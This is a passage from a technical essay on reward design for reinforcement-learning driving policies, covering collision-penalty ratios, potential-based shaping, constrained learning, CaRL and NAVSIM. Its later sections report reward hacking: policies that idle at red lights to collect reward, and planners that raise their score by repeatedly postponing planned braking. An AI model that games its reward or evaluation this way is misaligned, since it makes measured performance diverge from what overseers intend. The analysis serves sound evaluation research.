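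With unlimited time and no discounting, staying in the queue is best because the car is sure to arrive. With nine steps left and nine places to go, staying succeeds 0.2% of the time and overtaking 13%. A PPO policy that received the remaining time learned when to switch to overtaking. Policies without it settled on fixed mixtures of staying and overtaking that varied between training runs. The time-aware policy earns more reward but drives more dangerously near the deadline. With one step left and one place to go, overtaking is still better unless the collision penalty exceeds 3 points, three times the reward for arriving.

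Papers often omit these details. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, lists the handling of time limits among the overlooked choices that affect the final policy. Of ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. A reader needs all four to work out whether a policy would earn a higher return by crashing than by waiting.

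### Potential-based shaping

A designer may want to guide training without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that does this:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ can be any function that rates states. The car gains reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses reward by moving to one with a lower potential. Without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward guarantees that the best policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

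*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts potential-based shaping with direct shaping, which adds the potential itself to the reward at every step. A car parked in the exact centre of its lane receives 1 point per step from a direct lane-centre reward. If the designer uses the same rating as a potential, with a discount factor of 0.99, the car receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step, so the shaping term no longer rewards idling.

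The guarantee comes from adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential is the same whatever the car does, so the only remaining term that depends on the policy is the potential of the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this potential has to be zero.

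He gives an example with two possible endings, worth 0 and 100 points. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending earns more whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. The same can happen in driving. Suppose the potential is the number of metres the car has covered, a collision incurs a 600-point penalty and the designer does not discount rewards. A car that crashes after 900 metres gets 900 − 600 = 300 points, while one that waits safely at 100 metres until time runs out gets 100. Setting the final potential to zero changes the returns to −600 and 0.

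Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode also resolves the conflict over negative rewards. A penalty of 1 per step is the same as a constant potential of 100, because each ordinary step gives 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. The last step must then give 0 − 100 = −100, the same discounted total as receiving −1 on that step and every step after it, forever. A DQN can therefore use negative rewards to encourage exploration without giving the car a reason to crash.

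The potential can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial action values already include the potential. If the potential is low in risky states, the learner has information about the danger before it has crashed there, although crashes and other true rewards still determine the final values.

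This makes potential-based shaping unsuitable for penalising near misses in themselves. Suppose the potential is −10 times a risk measure between 0 and 1, and the risk during a close pass rises from 0 to 0.8, stays there for a step and returns to 0. The shaping rewards are −7.92, +0.08 and +8, which add up to exactly zero once later rewards are discounted. The car loses points as it enters danger and gets them back when it leaves, so the near miss carries no net penalty. A designer who wants the policy to prefer the less risky of two crash-free drives has to change the objective, for example by adding a risk penalty that the car does not get back.

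In May 2026, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, used this kind of shaping to train a collision-risk predictor. Their system controls the traffic around a car in CARLA and creates situations that the car could physically survive but that its driving policy handles badly. Collisions are too rare to train the predictor quickly, so its training target includes a potential based on the distance d to the nearest hostile vehicle:

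$$y_t = C_t + \gamma\,\hat\rho(s_{t+1}) + \gamma F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t), \qquad F(s) = \frac{\kappa}{d(s)}$$

Here C_t is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, ρ̂ is the network's output, and F is the potential itself. With κ = 1 m and γ = 0.99, closing the gap from 5 m to 4 m adds about 0.05 to the target, even if no crash follows. Shaping lowers the network's learned values by F, so Ruan and colleagues add F back when they use the prediction.

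However, the cancellation is incomplete because the network's output cannot be negative. At a distance of 5 m, F is 0.2. If the true risk there is 0.05, the network would have to output −0.15 to correct the estimate. Since it cannot, the final estimate is at least 0.2. The predicted risk is therefore never below κ/d, and a vehicle that passes close by without danger still counts as a hazard.

Training on the generated situations reduced a driving policy's average collision rate on held-out test routes from 85% to 7%, compared with 13% for situations from another generator. Ruan and colleagues' ablation tests the risk signal as a whole, so it does not show how much the shaping term contributed.

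## Setting the size of each term

The effect of a 600-point collision penalty depends on how many points the other terms add up to over a whole drive. A designer can work this out before training by imagining a few drives and adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues include this calculation among eight checks for reward functions, which they applied to published work on driving.

### A crash or a parked car

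The simplest check compares the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, so a reward function should give it the higher return. Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could score this way, seven gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

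The table shows five of the nine, without discounting. CIRL is a system for city driving in CARLA, and LeTS-Drive steers a car through crowds of pedestrians.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

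CIRL's reward function gives 1 point per km/h of speed at every step of a tenth of a second, so a car doing 60 km/h gains 600 points per second. The function subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle and 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane. Less than two seconds of driving at 60 km/h offsets both penalties. The collision penalty is larger than the 60 points for a single step, but small compared with the 36,000 points gained over the 600 steps of a 1 km trip.

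The calculation needs some assumptions. Where a paper gave no route length, Knox and colleagues assumed 1 km, and they credited each car with near-ideal driving up to the crash. These choices rarely matter much. With CIRL's function, the crash has the higher return on any route longer than about 60 metres. One of the seven failures is less worrying than the others, because its designers wrote it for a racing game. (The paper prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The figure in the table includes it and matches the rest of their calculation.)

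### The indifference point

The intersection and LeTS-Drive functions pass this check, but that only means that a certain crash scores worse than parking. The next check asks how often a car may crash before parking becomes the better choice. Suppose a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. Driving and parking have the same value when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{trip}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

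For the intersection function, p is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835, which means about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is 20 metres long, so the car covers about 110 metres per crash. This crash rate is the function's indifference point, where driving and staying parked give the same return, and a policy that crashes less often gets a higher return than a parked car. For LeTS-Drive, the indifference point is 1.02 km per crash.

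Knox and colleagues compared these figures with those for US drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the fewest kilometres per police-reported crash. They also made a rough estimate for drunk drivers of that age by multiplying the crash risk by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, gives a higher return for driving than for parking when a policy crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenage drivers.

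By these ratios, a drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km and a sober one about once every 75,000 km. Knox and colleagues treat these figures as very rough bounds on the risk that US society accepts, since it bans drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the reward functions. Police reports miss many minor collisions, while a simulator can count every contact. The intersection and LeTS-Drive tasks also consist entirely of difficult driving, where people crash more often per kilometre. But neither difference is likely to account for a factor of 2,000.

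Changing the time limit can also move an indifference point, even if the collision penalty stays the same. In the intersection task, a parked car loses 0.01 points per step until time runs out after 20 seconds. For intersections with a blocked view, the same designers allowed 60 seconds. Parking then has a return of −3 instead of −1. If nothing else changes, the indifference point falls from about 110 metres per crash to 47, so a policy can crash more often and still score better than parking.

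### Kilometres per crash

The calculation becomes very short if parking scores 0 and progress earns a fixed m points per kilometre. A car that drives D kilometres for every crash earns mD points and loses the collision penalty P. It breaks even with a parked car when the two are equal:

$$D = \frac{P}{m}$$

The method of Knox and colleagues gives the same answer for a trip of any length L. A successful trip is worth mL and a crash halfway mL/2 − P, so the number of successful trips per crash at the indifference point is

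$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P}{mL} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Adding the half trip before the crash and multiplying by L leaves P/m.

With a reward of 100 points per kilometre and a crash penalty of 600, the indifference point between driving and parking is 6 km per crash. A designer who wants driving to score higher than parking only above 100,000 km per crash needs a penalty of 10 million. Keeping the penalty at 600 and reducing the reward to 0.006 points per kilometre would have the same effect, because only the ratio of penalty to reward matters. Discounting doesn't move the indifference point if the risk of a crash is the same at every step, because the average reward per step at that point is zero, however the steps are weighted.

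A trained policy can be much safer than its indifference point, because a crash always lowers the return, and if careful driving loses no progress, even a small penalty favours it. The ratio of crash penalty to progress reward matters when safety and speed conflict. Suppose driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 causes one extra crash per hour. Each hour, the car gains 10 km, worth 1,000 points, and loses 600 points for the crash, so the faster policy has the higher return (ignoring any rewards it misses after the crash). With a penalty of 10 million, the extra speed raises the return only if it causes less than one extra crash in 10,000 hours.

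If risk penalties subtract an average of k points per kilometre, the indifference point rises to P/(m − k). Once k reaches m, the penalties cancel all the reward for progress, and even a car that never crashes scores no higher than a parked one.

The collision penalty can also suggest a size for the risk penalty when risky manoeuvres cause fewer crashes in simulation than on real roads. For example, a late cut-in might cause a crash one time in 10,000 on a real road but never in the simulator. If the collision penalty is 10 million points, the penalty for the cut-in should be 1,000 points, which the car earns in 10 km. If the collision penalty is 600 points, the cut-in penalty should be 0.06 points, which the car earns in 60 centimetres. If that seems far too low, the collision penalty is probably too low as well.

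Raw weights can be misleading. In a recent example, Yu and colleagues say they gave priority to safety when they set the weights for their connected cars. Their collision penalty is 50 and their progress weight is 0.5. If the program measures progress in metres, driving earns 500 points per kilometre, so the indifference point is 0.1 km per crash, summed over all the cars. This leaves out their time-to-collision penalty, which discourages driving, and a bonus of 100 points when every car arrives, which encourages it. Abouelazm and colleagues set weights by rank, but a ranking doesn't specify how many kilometres of progress a crash should cancel.

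Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, so if a kilometre of travel is worth $1, a crash that kills one person should cancel the reward for 11.6 million kilometres. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, have no agreed price. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had used money as its objective.

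### When the penalty stops the car

With a crash penalty of 10 million, a policy that crashes every half a kilometre would have to become 200,000 times safer before driving earned more reward than staying parked. It may therefore get stuck in the local optimum of not moving.

In the limiting case, the reward contains only a collision penalty. In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) compared a reward based on vision-language models with two such baselines, in which the car lost 1 point for a collision and otherwise received 0. They trained one baseline policy with PPO and the other with SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions with a built-in entropy bonus), for a million steps each and with three random seeds.

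| Result in CARLA | Penalty only, SAC | Penalty only, PPO | Penalty plus speed reward, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.37 km/h | 0.43 km/h | 21.4 km/h |
| Distance per episode | 4.7 m | 14.8 m | 664 m |
| Trips completed without a crash | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The penalty was only 1 point, but progress earned nothing, so the ratio of penalty to progress reward was infinite. A policy could get the maximum score of 0 by keeping the car parked, without learning anything about traffic. Wasif and colleagues note that staying still is often the best strategy under this reward.

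The reward in the third column has the opposite fault. It gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed cancel the penalty for a crash. It also penalises lane offset and steering. The car drove, but it rarely arrived without crashing.

Rewarding progress does not always get the car moving. Another baseline rewarded distance and overtaking, with a collision penalty of 5, yet its car averaged 1.25 km/h and covered 28 metres per episode. Wasif and colleagues describe it as driving aggressively, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. None of their tests varied the collision penalty alone, so they do not show how large it can be before a learner stops driving.

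A good starting policy reduces the advantage of parking over driving. Yu and colleagues first trained their policy on recordings of real traffic, partly by imitation, and then fine-tuned it in CARLA. Its performance stabilised after about 250 episodes, compared with more than 800 for a simpler version without this pretraining. This is evidence of faster learning, but their collision penalty was far too small to test whether a good start prevents a policy from learning to park. By the rule above, if the penalty were 10 million, parking would still score higher than a starting policy that drove 1,000 km per crash.

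The other remedy, raising the collision penalty gradually, can follow the same rule. If progress earns 100 points per kilometre and the policy crashes every half a kilometre, driving scores higher than parking as long as the penalty is below 50. Once the policy reaches 5 km per crash, the designer can raise the penalty to just under 500, and so on up to 10 million. Knox and colleagues regard the reduced weight as temporary reward shaping, after which the policy is trained on the true objective.

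They did not test this method, and its last stages would be slow. At 50 km/h, a policy that drives 100,000 km per crash crashes once every 2,000 hours of simulated driving, so telling whether the policy was ready for the next increase would take many thousands of hours. The two remedies work best together because a good starting policy lets the designer skip the early stages and begin with a larger penalty.

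### The other six checks

Knox and colleagues consider a reward function faulty if it fails either of the two comparisons above, uses unsafe shaping, or contains learnable loopholes. They treat failure of any of their other four checks as a warning.

Shaping is unsafe unless the designer has a good argument that it won't change which policy is best. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward. Only three reported the return. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because the reward favoured crashing.

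To find a loophole, the designer takes a drive in which the trained car did something undesirable, changes only that behaviour, and compares the returns. If the original drive scores higher, the reward encourages the fault. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, found a loophole while training a car to stop at red lights and pedestrian crossings. They first penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance. It stopped too early when the distance was long, and when the distance was shorter, it learned to avoid the penalty and break the rules. They solved this by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at the stop line, so that stopping at a light became the same task as stopping behind a car.

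The warnings are easier to check from a written list. To find missing outcomes, a designer can compare the reward terms with everything the drive affects, including fuel, pollution, wear on the car, and people outside it. Redundant terms measure the same outcome twice. For example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car, but the designer can't remove either one entirely, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair charge also covers wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into its parts and dropping only the part for repair costs.

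An incomplete task description is also a warning sign, as the two time limits at the intersection show. The last check, for trial-and-error tuning, needs more explanation because the practice is so common.

### Tuning by trial and error

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked in much the same way. They wrote down a sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

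Tuning the weights on trial versions of the policy catches obvious failures, such as a car that drives in circles. But the designer is then changing the definition of the task to suit one learner. The weights may work only with that algorithm and that amount of training, and designers often train the final policy for longer than the trial versions. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward favours the one the designer used for tuning.

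The method can also hide a bad ratio. If a designer lowers the collision penalty because the car will not move, and the car then starts to drive, the change has fixed a learning problem by making crashes more acceptable. Later tests of driving style will not reveal this unless someone calculates the indifference point.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested these concerns in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments confirmed that a reward function can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found overfitting there too. The experts typically judged how good or bad each action was in each state separately, which leads to mistakes because a learner maximises the sum of rewards over time.

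The reward that Braoui and colleagues published in 2026 illustrates the problem. They chose its values "after empirical fine-tuning": 2 points for obeying a signal, −10 for unsafe behaviour and −50 for a collision. Their formula also deducts 10 points for stopping without a reason. Each step lasts one second, so a car parked on a clear road loses more in six seconds than it would by crashing, even though the penalty for a crash is five times that for a single step of needless stopping.

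Their fast-driving policy nevertheless had no collisions in 25 test drives, which covered about 38 km in total, judging by the reported speeds and times. This is encouraging for a small project, but 38 km is far too short to show that the car drives more safely than the drunk teenager, who crashes once every 2,000 km.

Some researchers still tune reward weights by hand. Yu and colleagues, also in 2026, set theirs through "preliminary empirical tuning across repeated training runs". Wasif and colleagues leave automatic tuning to future work. Three papers are too few to show how common hand tuning is now, but none of them reports an indifference point or a target crash rate.

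Wasif and colleagues also tested Revolve, an automated search in which a language model writes candidate reward functions as code and an evolutionary algorithm keeps those that do best on a small set of drives that people have rated. The selected function can still be overfitted to those drives. Revolve's policies completed 83% of trips without a crash, compared with 73% for the best hand-written reward. But the standard deviation across Revolve's three seeds was 24 percentage points, so the gap may be due to chance.

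Knox and colleagues consider two kinds of trial and error legitimate. A designer may tune shaping terms freely if they are separate from the true reward, because shaping is part of the learning method. A designer may also change the true reward after watching a policy drive and learning something about what people want from the car. For example, if the oncoming driver has to brake hard whenever the policy passes the van, the designer has a good reason to penalise causing hard braking, but a car that never leaves its parking space does not justify reducing the crash penalty.

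## Adding, multiplying or ending the episode

In a weighted sum, a large enough reward for progress can offset the penalty for any near miss, so the sizes of the terms matter very much. Other ways of combining the terms depend less on those sizes but have their own weaknesses.

Take two 15-second drives past the parked van. In the late pass, the car pulls out in front of an oncoming driver, who has to brake hard, and covers 90% of its route. In the careful drive, the car waits for a gap and has covered 50% when time runs out. Both drives are comfortable and neither ends in a crash. The near miss comes when the late car has covered 30% of its route. If a complete route is worth 1 point, the drives score as follows:

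| Way of combining progress and risk | Late pass | Careful drive |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.2 for the near miss | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Subtract 0.6 for the near miss | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Multiply progress by 0.5 for the near miss | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| End the episode at the near miss | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rank safety above progress | second | first |
| Count near misses as a separate cost | progress 0.90, cost 1 | progress 0.50, cost 0 |

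With subtraction, the late pass scores higher unless the near-miss penalty exceeds 0.4 points. In heavier traffic, where the careful car covers only 20% of the route, the penalty has to exceed 0.7, so the same penalty may not be large enough on every road.

Multiplication removes a share of the progress instead of a fixed amount. A risky drive still scores more than a parked car, which makes no progress and scores 0, so the penalty gives the car no reason to stay parked. The drawback is that the car pulls out even when the traffic never leaves a safe gap, because the late pass scores 0.45 and waiting scores 0. A subtracted penalty of more than 0.9 would keep it behind the van.

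Ending the episode removes the reward for any progress the car had left to make, so the penalty is heavy near the start of a route and almost zero in the last few metres. If near misses end the episode, the policy never practises recovering from them, so termination suits crashes better.

A strict priority order ranks the careful drive first, however little progress it makes. If risk is either present or absent, a weighted sum with a penalty above 1 point gives the same order, because progress is worth at most 1. The two methods differ when risk is continuous. Every pass then carries slightly more risk than waiting, so a strict order keeps the car behind the van indefinitely. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2026 policy therefore needed a tolerance for small differences.

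### A separate cost with a limit

Constrained learning leaves near misses out of the reward and counts them as a cost. The designer sets a limit d on the average cost, and the learner looks for the policy π with the highest average return J_R that respects it:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J_C is the average number of near misses per drive. A common way to solve this is to give each near miss a price λ, called a multiplier, and adjust it during training. The policy maximises J_R − λJ_C, while the multiplier follows

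$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. The price rises while near misses exceed the limit and falls while they stay below it.

Suppose the limit is one near miss in ten drives, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. At first the policy always chooses the late pass, so J_C is 1 and λ rises by 0.09 per update. After five updates λ is 0.45, which lowers the late pass's score to 0.45, and the policy switches to waiting. J_C is then 0, and λ falls by 0.01 per update until it drops below 0.4 and the late pass scores higher again. From then on, the policy chooses the late pass in one update out of ten, which matches the limit.

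The multiplier settles near 0.4, the penalty at which the two drives have equal weighted sums. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable rate of near misses, and training adjusts the penalty to produce it.

The limit applies only to the average, so a policy can meet it while driving badly at one junction, if it drives carefully on most roads. In the example, training could also stop at an update when the policy always chooses the late pass, so the designer has to test the final policy. A limit on near misses is easier to enforce than one on crashes, because crashes are too rare for the learner to estimate their rate reliably.

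### CaRL: one reward for route completion

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, argue against adding up many shaped terms. Their reward pays only for progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. Each factor p_t is 1 while the car obeys a soft rule and falls towards 0 when it doesn't. Serious infractions end the episode, and some also incur a small terminal penalty T.

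| Infraction in CARLA | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Collision, running a red light | Episode ends, T = 1 |
| Leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying 30 m from the route, standing still for 90 s | Episode ends, T = 0 |
| Driving on the pavement or in the oncoming lane | Factor of 0 |
| Driving off the lane centre | Factor falls from 1 to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Factor falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit |
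| Time to collision too short | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | Factor between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps |

A car that crashes halfway along the route still earns 49 points, while a parked car earns 0, so the reward fails the first of Knox and colleagues' checks. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep T small so that an untrained car still starts driving.

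They compared this reward with that of Roach, a CARLA planner that also learns with PPO. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching the desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules calculate. These are mostly safe-state rewards, and they left a loophole at traffic lights. A car waiting at a red light matches the desired speed of zero, so it collects the speed reward without risking a crash. Because CARLA's lights are red most of the time, some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red. Many policies stopped doing this with further training, but even a fully trained one slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light.

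The main experiment varied the size of PPO's mini-batches. PPO collects driving experience, splits it into mini-batches and updates the network once for each. Larger mini-batches make the updates less noisy and let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues measured CARLA's driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for every infraction and has a maximum of 100. Each result is the mean of five training runs, with the standard deviation across runs:

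| Driving score | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's summed reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL's reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batches, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck in a local optimum in which it did not drive on many routes but still collected the rewards for position and heading. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

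Jaeger and colleagues hypothesise that less noisy updates make it harder to escape from a local optimum. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the network received too few updates. They enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much experience before each round of updates. If the total amount of experience stayed the same, the network received only a quarter as many updates, and a policy that had just begun to accelerate may have needed more. CaRL's reward improved under the same conditions, so the difference between the two rewards is real, but the experiment does not show that Roach's would have kept failing with more updates. When each reward has the mini-batch size that suits it, the gap is only 4 points.

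Larger mini-batches made much longer training practical. Jaeger and colleagues went from 10 million to 300 million samples, with mini-batches of 16,384, in a week on one eight-GPU server. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. The benchmark has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, with between 5 and 21 dangerous situations on each:

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
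| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

CaRL had about a seventh as many collisions with vehicles as Roach. Its 42-point lead can't be attributed to the reward alone, since CaRL also had thirty times as much training data, better PPO settings and a wider view of the road. Jaeger and colleagues don't report training with Roach's reward on 300 million samples.

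### What CaRL shows about risk penalties

CaRL contains a risk penalty. At each step, the program projects every road user one second ahead at constant speed, and if the car's outline would overlap another road user's, it halves the car's rewards for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Jaeger and colleagues report no test without this penalty, so their results are not evidence that a policy can do without it. The reward function that failed in their experiment mostly rewarded safe states.

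The penalty is substantial. If the car drives a 1 km route at CaRL's average test speed of 16.4 km/h, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, its future progress is worth about 4.6 points. A crash loses all of this and adds the terminal penalty, for a total loss of 5.6 points. A near miss loses about 2.3 points, two-fifths as much.

How well the factor works depends on how long the episode lasts. The factor applies only after the near miss, so in the late pass the car keeps its first 0.3 points and gets half of the next 0.6. If the simulation stops after 15 seconds, its total of 0.6 beats the careful drive's 0.5. If the episode continues, the careful car can finish the route and score 1, while the late car ends with 0.65 (before discounting, and ignoring the time both cars spend in the oncoming lane).

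Simulations in nuPlan last exactly 15 seconds, which caused another problem. A car that had finished its route could no longer gain or lose reward, so the policies drove aggressively to reach the end. Jaeger and colleagues added a safe-state term, a constant bonus for every step the car survives, which makes up 60 of the 100 available points.

With this bonus, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 on a nuPlan benchmark when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The best earlier planner based purely on learning scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1.

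A summed reward did even better on nuPlan. Jaeger and colleagues added up progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2 as in the benchmark's own score, and doubled the training data to a billion samples. The scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1, above those of the rule-based planner. In preliminary CARLA tests the same reward made driving worse, because a stationary car earns the full reward on every term except progress. On nuPlan the car starts at the human driver's speed, and recorded traffic may hit it if it stops, so parking is much less attractive and adding terms does less harm.

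The result has two limitations. The cars drove in the towns where they had trained, and Jaeger and colleagues used only PPO, which learns from sums of rewards over many steps. They warn that algorithms based on Q-learning, such as DQN, may have more difficulty learning from such a sparse reward.

### The NAVSIM score as a reward

NAVSIM's score, which many researchers now use as the reward for fine-tuning, combines multiplication with addition:

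$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress from 0 to 1. TTC and C are each 1 if the plan stays within the limits for time to collision and comfort, respectively, and 0 otherwise.

The late pass has a progress of 0.9 and violates the TTC limit, so it scores (4.5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.54. The careful drive has a progress of 0.5 and respects the limit, so it scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.79. If the late pass ended in an at-fault collision with the oncoming car, it would score 0 regardless of its progress.

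TTC has the same weight as the whole progress term. A comfortable plan that makes full progress but violates the TTC limit scores 7/12, the same as a comfortable plan that makes no progress but meets the limit. The risk penalty is therefore strong enough that no gain in progress can outweigh it. However, it applies only at a threshold, so a plan gets no credit for keeping more than the minimum margin.

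### Training on the score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (September 2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues examined whether planners whose NAVSIM scores had improved also drove better. They used published planners without retraining them and compared each version trained by imitation with its counterpart after reinforcement learning. They also included other methods of raising the score, such as TOAD, which searches for a high-scoring plan while the car is driving.

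The score leaves out some kinds of behaviour, and its original version gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 matched pairs of plans, with one plan in the correct lane and the other parallel to it in a lane for oncoming traffic. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of travel, but the mean difference in score was 0.00002. A car that stayed in the oncoming lane after passing the van would lose no points unless the score registered a danger there.

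Several planners got worse at following the driving direction or keeping to their lane as their scores rose. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and its lane-keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. NoRD, by contrast, improved on both measures as its score rose from 0.738 to 0.846. It chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have prevented odd behaviour, although its low starting score also left more room for improvement.

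Thresholds can also give different plans the same score. Plans failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of cases, so the comfort term gives nearly every plan the same 2 points out of 12. The planner DiffusionDrive v2 proposes many candidate plans for each scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates shared the top score although some wobbled more than others.

The simulated controller also makes differences between plans harder to detect, because NAVSIM scores the motion it produces when following a plan, and that motion is smoother than the plan itself. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the simulated motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues removed about 70% of the wobble from DiffusionDrive v2's plans, the average score changed by less than 0.01.

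The planners then ran in a simulator that gives them a new view every half second so they can replan. The 288 scenes came from situations where another planner had failed. In one condition, the usual controller followed the plans. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned.

| Change in score after optimisation | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
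| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

For three of the five planners, the gain turned into a loss. Reinforcement learning increased the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 with playback, but reduced it from 66 to 27 with the controller.

Repeated replanning seems to be part of the cause. In an earlier playback run, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans after reinforcement learning included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But half a second later, the next plan usually replaced that slowdown with a speed that was higher by 2.2 m/s on average. In 196 of 287 scenes this happened at every replanning step, compared with one scene for the version trained by imitation. NAVSIM's original score rates one four-second plan at a time, so a planner can get credit for braking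 later in the plan and then postpone the braking again in the next plan. This would explain the pattern, but Zhu and colleagues did not establish that it caused the loss in score.

The reversal shows that the measured improvement depended on one particular simulated controller, and a real car's controller would differ from it. It does not prove that these planners would drive worse on a road because, unlike in playback, a real car always has a controller and cannot follow every plan exactly.

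The study also independently tests Dang and colleagues' suspicion of reward hacking in planners trained on NAVSIM's original score. NAVSIM's extended score adds driving direction, lane-keeping and stricter comfort tests. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with it, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's from 0.029 to 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. NoRD kept most of its gain. Training on the original score can produce real improvements, but much of the gain for some planners depended on what that score left out.

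### Separate rewards for each metric

A single score also hides the reason why a plan did badly. A plan that leaves the road and one that hits a cyclist both get 0. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, give the planner a separate reward for each metric. The planner generates groups of 25 similar trajectories and learns a separate set of preferences for each metric m. Training maximises

$$J = \sum_m \alpha_m \sum_j p_j^{(m)}\,\bar r_j^{(m)}$$

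Here p is the probability of choosing trajectory j according to metric m, α is the weight of that metric, and r̄ is the trajectory's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Normalisation makes rare violations stand out. If one trajectory out of 25 violates the TTC limit, its normalised reward is −4.9, while each of the others gets +0.2. If all 25 violate the limit, they all get 0 and the metric has no influence. Normalisation also enlarges trivial differences, because it stretches a 1% spread in progress to the same scale as a 50% spread. The designer still has to choose the weights α.

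| Training reward | Extended score | No at-fault collision | Stayed on road | TTC kept | Progress |
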